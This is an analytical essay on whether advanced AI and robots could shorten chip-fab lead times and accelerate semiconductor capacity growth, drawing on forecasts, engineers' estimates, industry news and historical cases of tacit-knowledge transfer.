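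Mass production needs hardly any AI, unlike the other mechanisms, but it does need very large orders and a design that stays the same for years, as in Shulman's case where chip technology has stopped improving. Today a fab earns most of its profit in the few years when its process is near the leading edge, which discourages companies from building the same fab repeatedly. If AI kept inventing better processes, suppliers would have to keep changing their parts and would lose much of the benefit of scale.

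### Replacing the process

Modelers also expect AI to invent new ways of making chips. Shulman mentioned "new fab technologies, new nodes, and additional fabs" among the things AI would design. In principle this could shorten every stage, since a simpler process might need fewer tools, a smaller building and less time per wafer. But by Wei's figures, a new generation takes about two years longer than a fab that copies a proven process, so AI would have to shorten the research before a new process could save any time.

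How much AI could shorten a fab project depends partly on how much it learns from each trial. In the comments on Forethought's forum post, one reader suggested that superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people to cut costs by the same amount. The authors guessed in reply that it might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each unit produced. This would bring a sudden one-time improvement, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before. In a fab, learning more from each wafer would mean fewer learning cycles and a shorter ramp, though each cycle would still take weeks or months.

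Some proposals do without fabs. Forethought's last stage of industrial growth is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures and copy themselves in days or weeks. A commenter thought AI might reach this stage sooner with engineered organisms. If those organisms could make computing hardware directly, the commenter argued, fabs would not hold back growth. Another replied that this would require a superintelligent understanding of biology and might not be possible even then.

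Shulman raised a problem with growing computers the way nature grows brains. Every brain is wired differently, so nobody could simply copy an AI onto one. Chips are useful for AI because factories make them so precisely that the same software runs on all of them. A replacement for the fab would need the same uniformity, or its products would be worth much less than chips. *The Industrial Explosion* assumes AI only as capable as top human experts, so its estimate of roughly yearly doubling does not rely on growing computers this way.

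### AI 2040 and the argument about bottlenecks

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a year-by-year scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to *AI 2040* for 80,000 Hours. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the group's economic model, world GDP still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, even with the treaty's limits on robot production.

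The plan needs many chips because governments deliberately hold back new algorithms, so most AI progress comes from added computing power. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critic worries that if the treaty collapsed after years of this buildup, an intelligence explosion would run an estimated 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. If those speeds rise in proportion to computing power, the estimates imply that computing power would double about every 18 months between those years. The reply was that more computers can't shorten some steps, such as a week's wait between trying something and seeing the result.

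Forecasts for the next few years treat fabs as a much larger constraint. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) used supply-chain bottlenecks to project that AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project also estimated in 2025 that AI computing would draw 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a separate scenario, projects a lower figure of about 370 gigawatts by 2031. It projects that yearly growth will slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV lithography, and describes this slowdown as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. At 1.25-fold a year, computing power takes about three years to double. To double it every 18 months in the 2030s, the industry would have to overcome the limits behind this slowdown, presumably with the help of AI and robots.

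In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked whether the build-out could happen on schedule. The reader acknowledged that the scenario models some of the constraints, but said that shortages of power, memory, packaging, fab capacity or fab equipment might hold up computing for years, and that robots might not be able to build fabs reliably in time. The team agreed that these bottlenecks already limit growth but said they "don't bite hard enough" to prevent the growth rates in the scenario. The team added that anyone who believes AI companies are close to fully automating AI research should also expect those companies to be close to having robots that can build and run fabs.

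A commenter with long experience in industrial environments rejected that last step. The commenter argued that factories present such a wide range of problems that general human intelligence is often not enough, and even basic tasks need specialists. Folding sheet metal, for example, is extremely hard for machine learning. Even under extremely aggressive assumptions, self-building factories would take years to get running, with major delays from permits and raw material supply. The commenter also pointed out that SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only now reaching the stock market, while software companies founded later had become household names nearly a decade earlier.

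The SpaceX comparison is weak evidence, because people ran the company at human speed and a stock listing does not measure how fast it built rockets. The point about sheet metal is stronger. An AI could automate all of AI research without ever having folded sheet metal, so its success at research does not guarantee that it could do the folding. The team could reasonably answer that such an AI would learn quickly, but it would still need robots to practise with and time to make mistakes.

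## The chip engineers' case that intelligence is not the main limit

John Coleman, an engineer who builds AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States, estimates that capable AI would raise the growth of advanced-chip production only to about 17 or 18 percent a year. *John Coleman's Shortform* introduces his longer post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, which explains why growth would stay so slow. The post is undated, but Coleman wrote it with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model Anthropic released in September 2025, so it probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026.

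LessWrong's moderators seem to have rejected the post because of that help. It carries the notice "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work", which LessWrong's *Moderation Log* gives as a reason for rejecting posts. Coleman reports reviewing every line and writing most of the parts on robots and growth limits by hand, but many of the sources came from Claude, so the numbers need checking. Few outside experts are likely to have challenged the argument. It is still worth taking seriously because Coleman has inside knowledge of fabs and explains in detail where AI would and would not help.

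Coleman argues that if fabs cannot multiply quickly even with very capable AI, safety researchers could worry less about the chip production loop and more about faster routes, such as better algorithms. Coleman does not try to show that AI progress must be slow, and accepts that improvements in software alone might produce a takeoff in under a year.

### What faster office work would speed up

Coleman uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Coleman considers that speed a plausible order of magnitude for near-term systems, and scenarios such as *AI 2027* use similar speeds as a first step towards dangerously fast progress. Coleman first analyses this AI without robots, then adds them as a separate case.

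AI would still help a fab a great deal. It could trace defects to their causes, which is Coleman's own job, and search for better machine settings. It could also design the building, plan the logistics and schedule the construction crews. Coleman thinks the work of process, equipment and yield engineers might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, so that a shortage of office workers would no longer delay anything. That is more than the tenfold speed in the definition, presumably because many copies of the AI would work at once. Fabs are also short of technicians today, and AI could help train them.

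Coleman accepts almost everything the modelers claim about engineering and planning, but disagrees with them about how much of a fab's lead time those activities take up. Coleman thinks four other things take up most of it.

### Tools, wafers, concrete and construction work

The first limit is the supply of tools. According to Coleman, a chipmaker waits 12 to 18 months for an EUV tool. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab, which matches Coleman's own experience. ASML's suppliers would need time to expand even if AI did all their design and planning, because someone would still have to grind the optics and assemble and test the machines. The post gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV tools a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure must be right, because at Coleman's price of about $300 million each, 65 a quarter would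 bring in $78 billion a year, far more than ASML's total sales.

Engineers also have to run trial wafers to raise yield, and a single wafer can take months to pass through the fab. AI could analyse the results faster, but it would still have to wait for them.

Coleman's third limit is that some physical and chemical processes take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Crews run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that only appear with use, a step engineers call burn-in. The air in a new cleanroom also takes time to become clean enough for wafers. Coleman thinks no amount of intelligence can eliminate these waits.

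These waits are short compared with a project of three to five years. A fab has four levels, so even if builders waited a full month after pouring each one, the concrete would take up four months. They rarely need that long, because concrete gains most of its strength in the first week or two and builders can also use precast sections. Cleanroom filters replace the air many times an hour, so most of the delay there probably comes from cleaning and inspection, which more workers could speed up. Burn-in is harder to shorten, because a fault that appears after 1,000 hours of running will usually not show up in ten. But crews can run hundreds of tools at the same time, so burn-in delays the whole fab by weeks or months, however many tools it has.

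Fixed waits add up only when one has to follow another. Suppose the concrete took four months, burn-in took three, and the first wafer then took five, the slow end of the range for advanced processes. Together they would take a year, a third or less of the three to five years a fab takes today. The rest goes to construction and installation work, queues for tools and permits, and the repeated trials of the ramp. Physics may well rule out building and starting up a fab in three months, but it does not account for most of today's lead time.

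Construction is the last of the four. Coleman puts today's building times at 18 to 38 months and estimates that AI could save three to six months through better scheduling, logistics and coordination. Crews would still have to pour concrete and put up steel, bad weather would still stop them, and nobody could install the tools until the structure was finished.

The possible time saving is probably larger in the United States, where a fab takes twice as long to build as in Taiwan, according to Exyte's figures. Concrete hardens at about the same speed in both countries, so much of the American delay isn't due to physical limits, but better planning alone wouldn't remove it. An AI that did only office work could prepare a permit application in an afternoon, but officials would still decide how long to spend reviewing it, and building through the night would require more people or robots.

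### How a few months become a growth rate

Coleman's baseline is 7 percent growth a year for all chip manufacturing and 14 percent for processes of 7 nanometers and below, which include those used for AI chips. The 14 percent figure is a projection from the industry association SEMI. Coleman then raises both rates by 20 to 30 percent. The table shows the resulting doubling times.

| | Growth per year today | Growth per year with AGI | Doubling time today | Doubling time with AGI |
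|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | 10.2 years | 8.6–8.0 years |
| 7 nanometers and below | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 5.3 years | 4.5–4.1 years |

The modelers' central estimates of the doubling time for an automated economy are around one year. Over a decade, capacity growing by 18.2 percent a year would increase about fivefold, while capacity doubling every year would increase about a thousandfold.

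Coleman calls the figure of 20 to 30 percent growth "ultimately a guess" based on experience and reading. It is not derived from the four limits, and nothing in the post shows why it should be 20 percent rather than 5 or 200. Coleman is 70 to 80 percent confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident in the assumptions about AI.

We can check whether the guess fits the reasons given for it. If every fab takes three years and capacity grows by 14 percent a year, capacity under construction must be about 0.48 times capacity in operation. We can then suppose that AI shortens the lead time but companies keep that ratio the same.

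| Lead time | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 5.3 years |
| 2.5 years | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 2 years | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 7 months | 96% | about 1 year |

Coleman's range is equivalent to cutting a three-year lead time by six to eight months. The post implies a similar saving, with three to six months from construction and perhaps a few more from the ramp. Coleman's estimate makes sense if engineers and planners hold up a project for about a fifth of its length, and if AI doesn't affect how many fabs companies build at once.

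The second condition is the weaker one. Even if AI and robots cut the lead time to the year of fixed waits, capacity would take 21 months to double at today's ratio of capacity under construction to existing capacity. To double it every year, companies would also have to build more fabs at once, as the modelers expect them to. With a three-year lead time, that ratio would have to be about 15 times what 14 percent annual growth requires.

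How much chipmakers build today is partly their own choice. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to work very hard* quotes Wei as saying in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of AI demand. TSMC also admitted to being "very nervous" about an AI bubble, and a company that fears a bubble will not build everything its customers ask for. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more wafers than TSMC can make, said only that Nvidia's demand might force TSMC to double its capacity over the next decade, which is about 7 percent growth a year. By June 2026, without any AGI, TSMC had begun what Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, describes as an unprecedented expansion plan.

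Coleman multiplies the baseline, so the estimate includes this caution, even though that caution might no longer make sense once AI could do all office work. Such AI would be extremely valuable, and so would the chips to run it. Companies would then have much less reason than they do now to fear being left with empty fabs.

A chip engineer could answer that chipmakers cannot build fabs faster than toolmakers can equip them. That is a strong reply, but it also weakens the case for Coleman's number. If the supply of EUV tools sets the pace, finishing buildings sooner brings only a one-time gain of a few months. After that, ASML's output still limits how many new fabs can open each year. Growth would rise by 20 to 30 percent only if ASML's deliveries grew faster too. The estimate could therefore be too high, or it could be much too low because of the cautious baseline.

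Coleman asks what AGI would do to chip production over the next decade, but the 20 to 30 percent figure covers only the next two or three years. Nearly all the fabs that will open in that time are already under construction, so a modeler could accept the figure and still expect rapid growth later. After three years, capacity would be 1.48 times today's if it grew by 14 percent a year, and 1.65 times if it grew by 18.2 percent. The difference is small because a decision to build more fabs takes so long to have any effect. Coleman sees an advantage in this delay, because companies would have to order tools and break ground years before the extra chips arrived, giving researchers and governments time to notice and prepare.

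### Robots in a fab that already runs itself

Giving the AI humanoid robots hardly changes Coleman's answer. Coleman writes that leading-edge fabs are already fully automated, apart from maintenance and repair. Their purpose-built machines repeat the same motions millions of times, more reliably than a humanoid would and without contaminating the cleanroom. Coleman compares this to making waffles in one giant automatic oven, with a person standing by in case it breaks, rather than having a hundred people make them by hand.

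News about Coleman's employer, Samsung, supports the factual part of this. In *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper, 이 (2026) writes that machines in Samsung's fabs already do much of the core production work, such as moving wafers. People still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the facilities. Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team to automate as much of this human work as possible. It plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that the robots are likely to start with preventive maintenance, the regular servicing that keeps tools from breaking down.

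Samsung's competitors are preparing for the same change. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three big makers of memory chips, are reportedly working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). A shared standard is a modest step, but rivals probably wouldn't work on one together unless they expected to use many robots.

Coleman estimates that robots inside a fab would raise production by less than one percent, through less scrap and slightly better yield, even if they never made mistakes. A robot that mistook one seal for a similar one could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before trusting it. Coleman also doubts that the shortage of technicians will last. The post cites a McKinsey estimate that the industry could be short of 90,000 technicians, but a beginner's course takes eight to ten weeks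 and a full qualification about two years. Using AI to train people would be faster than manufacturing millions of robots.

Coleman considers capable humanoids extremely unlikely within ten years if only human researchers work on them, an opinion based largely on the views of a robotics professor. But Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, reports that Samsung plans to show a humanoid designed for precise factory work in January 2027 and wants AI to run its factories autonomously by 2030. Companies often miss such dates. Still, ten years now looks pessimistic for robots that do useful work in a fab, especially since a robot that services one kind of tool need not be humanoid or able to do anything else.

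The larger problem with the argument is that it concerns running fabs, while the modelers mainly want robots to build them. An existing fab may need few people, but building a large new one takes tens of millions of hours of work, and suppliers of tools and parts employ many more workers. Coleman mentions construction robots only briefly, saying they would have to be more reliable than people. If robots that worked all night closed just half the gap between American and Taiwanese building times, an American fab would open nine months sooner, a larger gain than Coleman expects from better planning. Robots would probably add little to the output of existing fabs, which are already automated, but they could still make new ones faster to build.

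### Executives who doubt it and companies that promise it

Chip executives tend to agree with Coleman about how hard the work is. Wei says there are "no shortcuts" to a new fab. Chen (2026) reports the view of Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, under the headline *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*. A veteran analyst expects Elon Musk's planned Terafab to take five to ten years to materialise, according to *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

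Huang made a similar point when Musk first described his plans for a giant fab. Zuhair's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Pushes Back on Elon Musk’s ‘Bold Plans’* reports him saying that the project would take more than building the plant, and that "the engineering, the science and the artistry of doing what TSMC does" were extremely hard. Huang was visiting Taiwan at the time. He appeared with Wei at TSMC's sports day in November 2025, where Wei told reporters that Huang had "asked for wafers" (Malay Mail, *Nvidia CEO*, 2025).

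"Artistry" suggests skills that TSMC's engineers have and could not easily write down. But Huang's company designs chips and depends on TSMC to make them, so he had reason to praise it. He was also talking about a newcomer with ordinary human engineers. His remark is good evidence that money and ambition are not enough, but only weak evidence about what a very capable AI could learn.

Huang's own company sells AI to chipmakers by promising to make their fabs faster. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung and Nvidia to build an AI Megafactory to transform semiconductor manufacturing* (2025) reports that, a week before the sports day, Samsung announced a facility with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors that would bring AI into every stage of its chipmaking. The plan includes a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a fab in which engineers can test changes. Nvidia says such copies shorten the time from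 design to operations, and describes Samsung's as a significant step toward "a fully autonomous fab". In a separate announcement, Nvidia promises that the same technology will speed up SK Hynix's production ramp.

Neither announcement includes an estimate of how many months a chipmaker would save. The only large figure is a 20-fold speedup in computational lithography, the calculation that adjusts the patterns on a mask so that they print correctly on the wafer. Samsung says it has already achieved this speedup. If the calculation for a new set of masks used to take two weeks, it would now take less than a day, but the wafers would still spend 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. The speedup would therefore shorten the whole process by only about a tenth, much as Coleman would predict.

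A faster ramp would matter more, because the ramp takes one to two years. Coleman and the companies selling the technology both expect AI to find the causes of defects much sooner, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A chipmaker could settle part of the question by publishing how long its ramps took with and without these systems.

Musk expects large gains from a different source, custom-made equipment. After visiting TSMC and Samsung fabs, he said that neither company uses it, whereas Tesla excels at building its own. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that he wants to start the Terafab with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers, and design new ones wherever a bottleneck appears. If this worked, it would loosen the limit that Coleman puts first, although modifying a tool is much easier than replacing ASML's. Wei is willing to discuss who would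 own such a fab but insists that TSMC would have to run it. Some people in the industry think chipmakers are afraid of passing their know-how to Musk's engineers, though Wei did not give that as his reason.

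## Tacit process knowledge: can AI acquire what engineers have not written down?

Wei's insistence that TSMC would have to run any Terafab implies that TSMC's engineers know things a newcomer could not learn by buying the same machines. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh researchers who studied how countries learned to build nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, so that others can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. How much of it AI could acquire depends a lot on whether it can be put into words.

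### What a newcomer would lack

Some of what TSMC knows is already written down, but outsiders cannot see it. A fab's computers store its recipes (the temperature, pressure, gas flow and time for each step) and readings from its tools. TSMC could give these records to an AI, so the obstacle is permission. Companies guard such information closely. In Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML says that even inside the company, only selected employees can see its EUV knowledge.

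Other knowledge is unrecorded, although a worker could explain it or a sensor could log it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a machine in Taiwan that needs particular settings to prevent a particular problem, and perhaps only the person who looks after the machine knows this. Intel's engineers once found that the length of a hose cooling an electrode had a catastrophic effect on their process. The length was easy to measure, but somebody had to suspect that it mattered before anyone would record it.

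Practised skill is harder to pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. In a fab, a technician might be able to tell by feel that a seal has seated properly, or by sound that a pump will soon fail.

An AI can learn from video and sound, so a camera and a microphone might capture a skill that its owner could never describe. Touch is harder to record. Clara Collier, who moderated Lee's debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers still lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as radar and lidar do for self-driving cars.

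Diagnosing a fault can require records, memory and judgment together. If defects rise, an engineer might check the tool's records, remember that it drifted after its last service, and judge from the pattern of defects on the wafer whether this is the same problem. An AI with only the records would lack information about the earlier drift unless someone had written it down.

Changing a supplier can also expose knowledge that a company didn't realise it was relying on. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs run their own gas systems, but its Arizona fab outsources this to the gas company Linde. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Steven Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the ruined wafers may not explain the whole drop.

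Sometimes not even the engineers know everything a process depends on. Steven Megli, who helped manage an Intel fab in Arizona, says in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level* that a difference in humidity between two factories can change yield substantially. His team spent weeks matching the air in Arizona to the air in Oregon, where Intel had developed the process. Until somebody noticed the effect, no interview with an engineer would have revealed that the process worked partly because of Oregon's air. An AI could find such a cause only by comparing fabs or running experiments.

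### If every chip worker vanished

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. They were discussing self-sufficient AI, which Cotra defines as AI with enough robots, mines, power plants and factories to keep increasing its own population if every human died.

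Cotra replied that companies may already have trained AI on the workers' tasks by then, because automating them is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Alternatively, Cotra said, AI may become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

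Her first reply requires companies to let AI into their fabs while the experts are still there. Her second reply doesn't depend on that, but the AI would need machines to practise on, wafers it could ruin and enough time for its learning cycles.

Lee doubted that the incentive was so strong, because if people don't slow a fab down, replacing them saves only their salaries. Collier and Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand that Cotra expects. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. He wondered whether the main bottleneck was passing Taiwanese expertise on to Americans, but said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

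Collier also pointed out, against Cotra's first reply, that TSMC has good reason to pay for AI that can do its engineers' work, but a firm that makes one obscure component may not. This matters for ASML's more exotic suppliers, where only a few people may know how to make a part. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs. If one missing part held up the whole industry, somebody would presumably pay to automate its production, but the AI would have few workers to learn from.

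Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee, whose median is 50 years, sees less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the gap, because Lee is at least as worried about robots' hands, energy use and repair costs. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Even if he completely changed his mind about tacit knowledge, he could still expect self-sufficient AI to take decades.

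They disagree less about AI that directs people. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing willing workers with cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do everything. He expects this to take tens of millions of workers, since every mine and telephone pole needs somebody nearby. A fab project can still use human workers, so this earlier milestone is more relevant to fabs.

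Each also named evidence that would change their views. Cotra would expect slower progress if automation did not take over more of the AI supply chain in the next few years, and wants researchers to map how many people each part of it needs. Lee would shorten his forecast if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, especially if they were cheap and easy to repair.

The scenario in which the workers vanish is a worst case, because all their knowledge is lost at once. AI is actually arriving while they are still at work, so how long it needs to learn what they know will depend on whether they and their employers help it. Past transfers of know-how show how much difference that help makes.

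### When the experts help

Intel used to let its engineers change machines and settings when they moved a process to a new factory. They made many changes to try to improve the process, so the staff at each factory had to learn how to raise its yield almost from scratch. For one generation of chips, the new factory took about a year to match the original factory's yield.

In the 1990s Intel adopted a rule called Copy Exactly, and its factories came to use the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning and even paint. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalls telling the 21 people at the meeting that they could vote on the rule but that he had 22 votes. He compares the result to McDonald's fries, which taste the same everywhere, and says the rule "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to adjust things locally.

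Engineers following the rule compare the new factory with the old one in four stages. They start with physical inputs, such as gas flows and temperatures, and copy the equipment down to the number of bends in a pipe. They then compare the result of each process step, such as film thickness, then small test structures on the wafer, and finally the finished chips. If a measurement differs, they have to find the cause. They are not allowed to change another setting to compensate, because that could create a second mismatch that nobody is measuring.

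This makes faults much easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the metal wiring of one process, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. Intel estimated the search would have taken many weeks if the factories had differed in other ways. Intel also reported that two new factories using the method matched the original's yield from the start.

Copy Exactly can reproduce important details of a process, such as the length of a hose, even if nobody knows they are important. This supports the modelers in the case Shulman described, where companies build the same kind of fab again and again. The method helps much less if AI keeps redesigning the process, because any change could upset something that nobody knew was important. Intel advised against using it while developing a new process. Intel also had experienced engineers at both the original fab and the new one,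 and its early results with the method come from the 1990s, when processes were far simpler.

TSMC's first American fab shows that an owner's willingness to share know-how isn't always enough. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC decided in 1996 to build WaferTech in Washington state and needed four years to get it running normally. Even then, its profit margin on identical products was 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, blamed costs, people and culture, so the four years include more than the time it takes to pass on know-how.

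TSMC prepared much more thoroughly for Arizona. Hundreds of American recruits began arriving at its site in Tainan, Taiwan, in April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Some clashed with veteran staff over TSMC's top-down management, Fortune (2023) reports. TSMC also sent experts to Arizona, moving hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families there within two years, according to the technology magazine Rest of World. Nenni's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* gives a later figure, from Taiwanese press reports, of more than 1,000 engineers on three-year assignments.

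TSMC's Arizona plant put its first trial wafers into production in April 2024. Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* quotes Wei as saying they had "a very good yield." That October, Rick Cassidy, who ran the Arizona business, said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Wei also said he was confident that Arizona would match Taiwan's quality and reliability (Hawkins, 2024).

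Patel and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison is skewed in Arizona's favour. TSMC had been running the same process in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers had already worked out the best settings. Arizona also began mostly with small chips of about 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800.

Chip size has a large effect on yield, because one defect can ruin a chip. In a simple model, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 percent of the small chips would work but only 45 percent of the large ones. If Arizona's wafers had twice as many defects, 82 percent of its small chips would still work. A four-point lead therefore can't show that Arizona runs the process better than Taiwan unless both were making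 similar chips. The lead does suggest that TSMC had moved a mature process to another continent, with many newly trained staff, and reached a competitive yield within months of the first wafers.

Most of the training took place while the fab was still being built, so it need not have added much to the lead time. The shortage of experienced people was more serious. Patel and colleagues mention it as one obstacle to a rumoured TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates, because TSMC has a limited number of Taiwanese engineers who can start up a fab abroad. If each of the nearly 20 plants TSMC now has under construction needed 1,000 experienced engineers from elsewhere, that would be about a quarter of its roughly 83,000 employees. Fabs in Taiwan need fewer because experienced engineers already live nearby, but an industry that doubled every year would soon run out of people to train new engineers.

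AI could remove this shortage even if it learned no faster than people do. A company has to train each new group of recruits for a year or more, but it could train an AI once and copy it to every site. Each copy would still have to learn the quirks of its own machines, but Copy Exactly would keep those quirks to a minimum.

### When the owner refuses

People can carry know-how to a rival without their old employer's consent. Liang Mong Song worked for TSMC and Samsung before he joined SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and brought engineers with him. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that he raised the yield of SMIC's 14-nanometer process from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year. SMIC already had a fab and the machines, so it seems to have lacked mainly the knowledge in those engineers' heads. Low and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey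 of seven semiconductor experts on what China most needed to make its own chipmaking equipment. The experts rated skilled people about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and machines to inspect.

Documents seem to be much less useful without people who know the work. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Stalin gave the project top priority and had excellent physicists, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project, and its bomb had a significantly different design. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both countries had to reinvent much of the bomb.

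Missing know-how may not account for all four years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. A group copying a fab would similarly need tools and materials as well as knowledge.

The American bomb project shows how easily experts underestimate practical work. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. Three years later, his laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how tasks that had looked simple, such as adapting a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, turned out to be difficult engineering problems.

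Even good simulations did not replace the experts. By the 1990s, American weapons designers had programs of up to a million lines of code, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs still needed human judgement. Designers have an obvious interest in saying so. A modern AI might also learn some of that judgement from thousands of past decisions, which those programs were not built to do.

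*Knowing Machines* gives three reasons not to overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. Later teams know from earlier ones roughly how hard the task is, they can borrow skills from related industries, and they may find a simpler design that works. All three could help an AI in chipmaking. Many retired engineers and less secretive fabs could also provide some of the knowledge that TSMC would not share.

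China's attempt to build an EUV tool tests this with chipmaking equipment. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, and export controls now forbid it, but the project has recruited former ASML engineers. Reuters reports that they completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had made no working chips. People close to the project said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though insiders thought 2030 was more realistic.

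The veterans could bring only what ASML itself knew. Researchers struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes, which take months to produce, and the prototype was far larger and cruder than ASML's machines. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low and colleagues, so a newcomer would need to hire or imitate experts from many companies. An AI trained at TSMC would have the same difficulty, because watching engineers use an EUV tool would not teach it to polish the mirrors.

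Low and colleagues forecast China's progress from ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to go from its first EUV consortium, in 1997, to TSMC's first commercial 5-nanometer chips. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when it began a serious effort, gives 2044. The prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which suggests 2037 to 2039. But these dates assume that China will take as long as ASML did, so they can't be used to tell whether the veterans' knowledge saves time.

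China's progress so far gives a rough check on how much time the veterans saved. ASML's demonstration machines arrived 9 to 11 years after the first consortium. China reached a similar stage in 10 years counting from its 2015 plan, which would mean the veterans saved almost no time, or in 4 years counting from 2021, which would mean they more than halved it. At the faster pace, China would reach commercial production around 2030. That is probably too optimistic, because the prototype contains parts from old ASML machines and nobody can salvage enough of those to supply an industry.

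News from 2026 fits a slower pace. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still made no chips. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex has since shown an EUV light source, but its power falls far short of what commercial chipmaking needs, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

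China is further along with immersion DUV machines, an older type of lithography tool that prints coarser patterns. It has begun mass-producing them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James reports that the planned output is about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that he had not yet heard of any fab using an earlier Chinese lithography machine for mass production, years after its announcement.

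### How AI could learn the work

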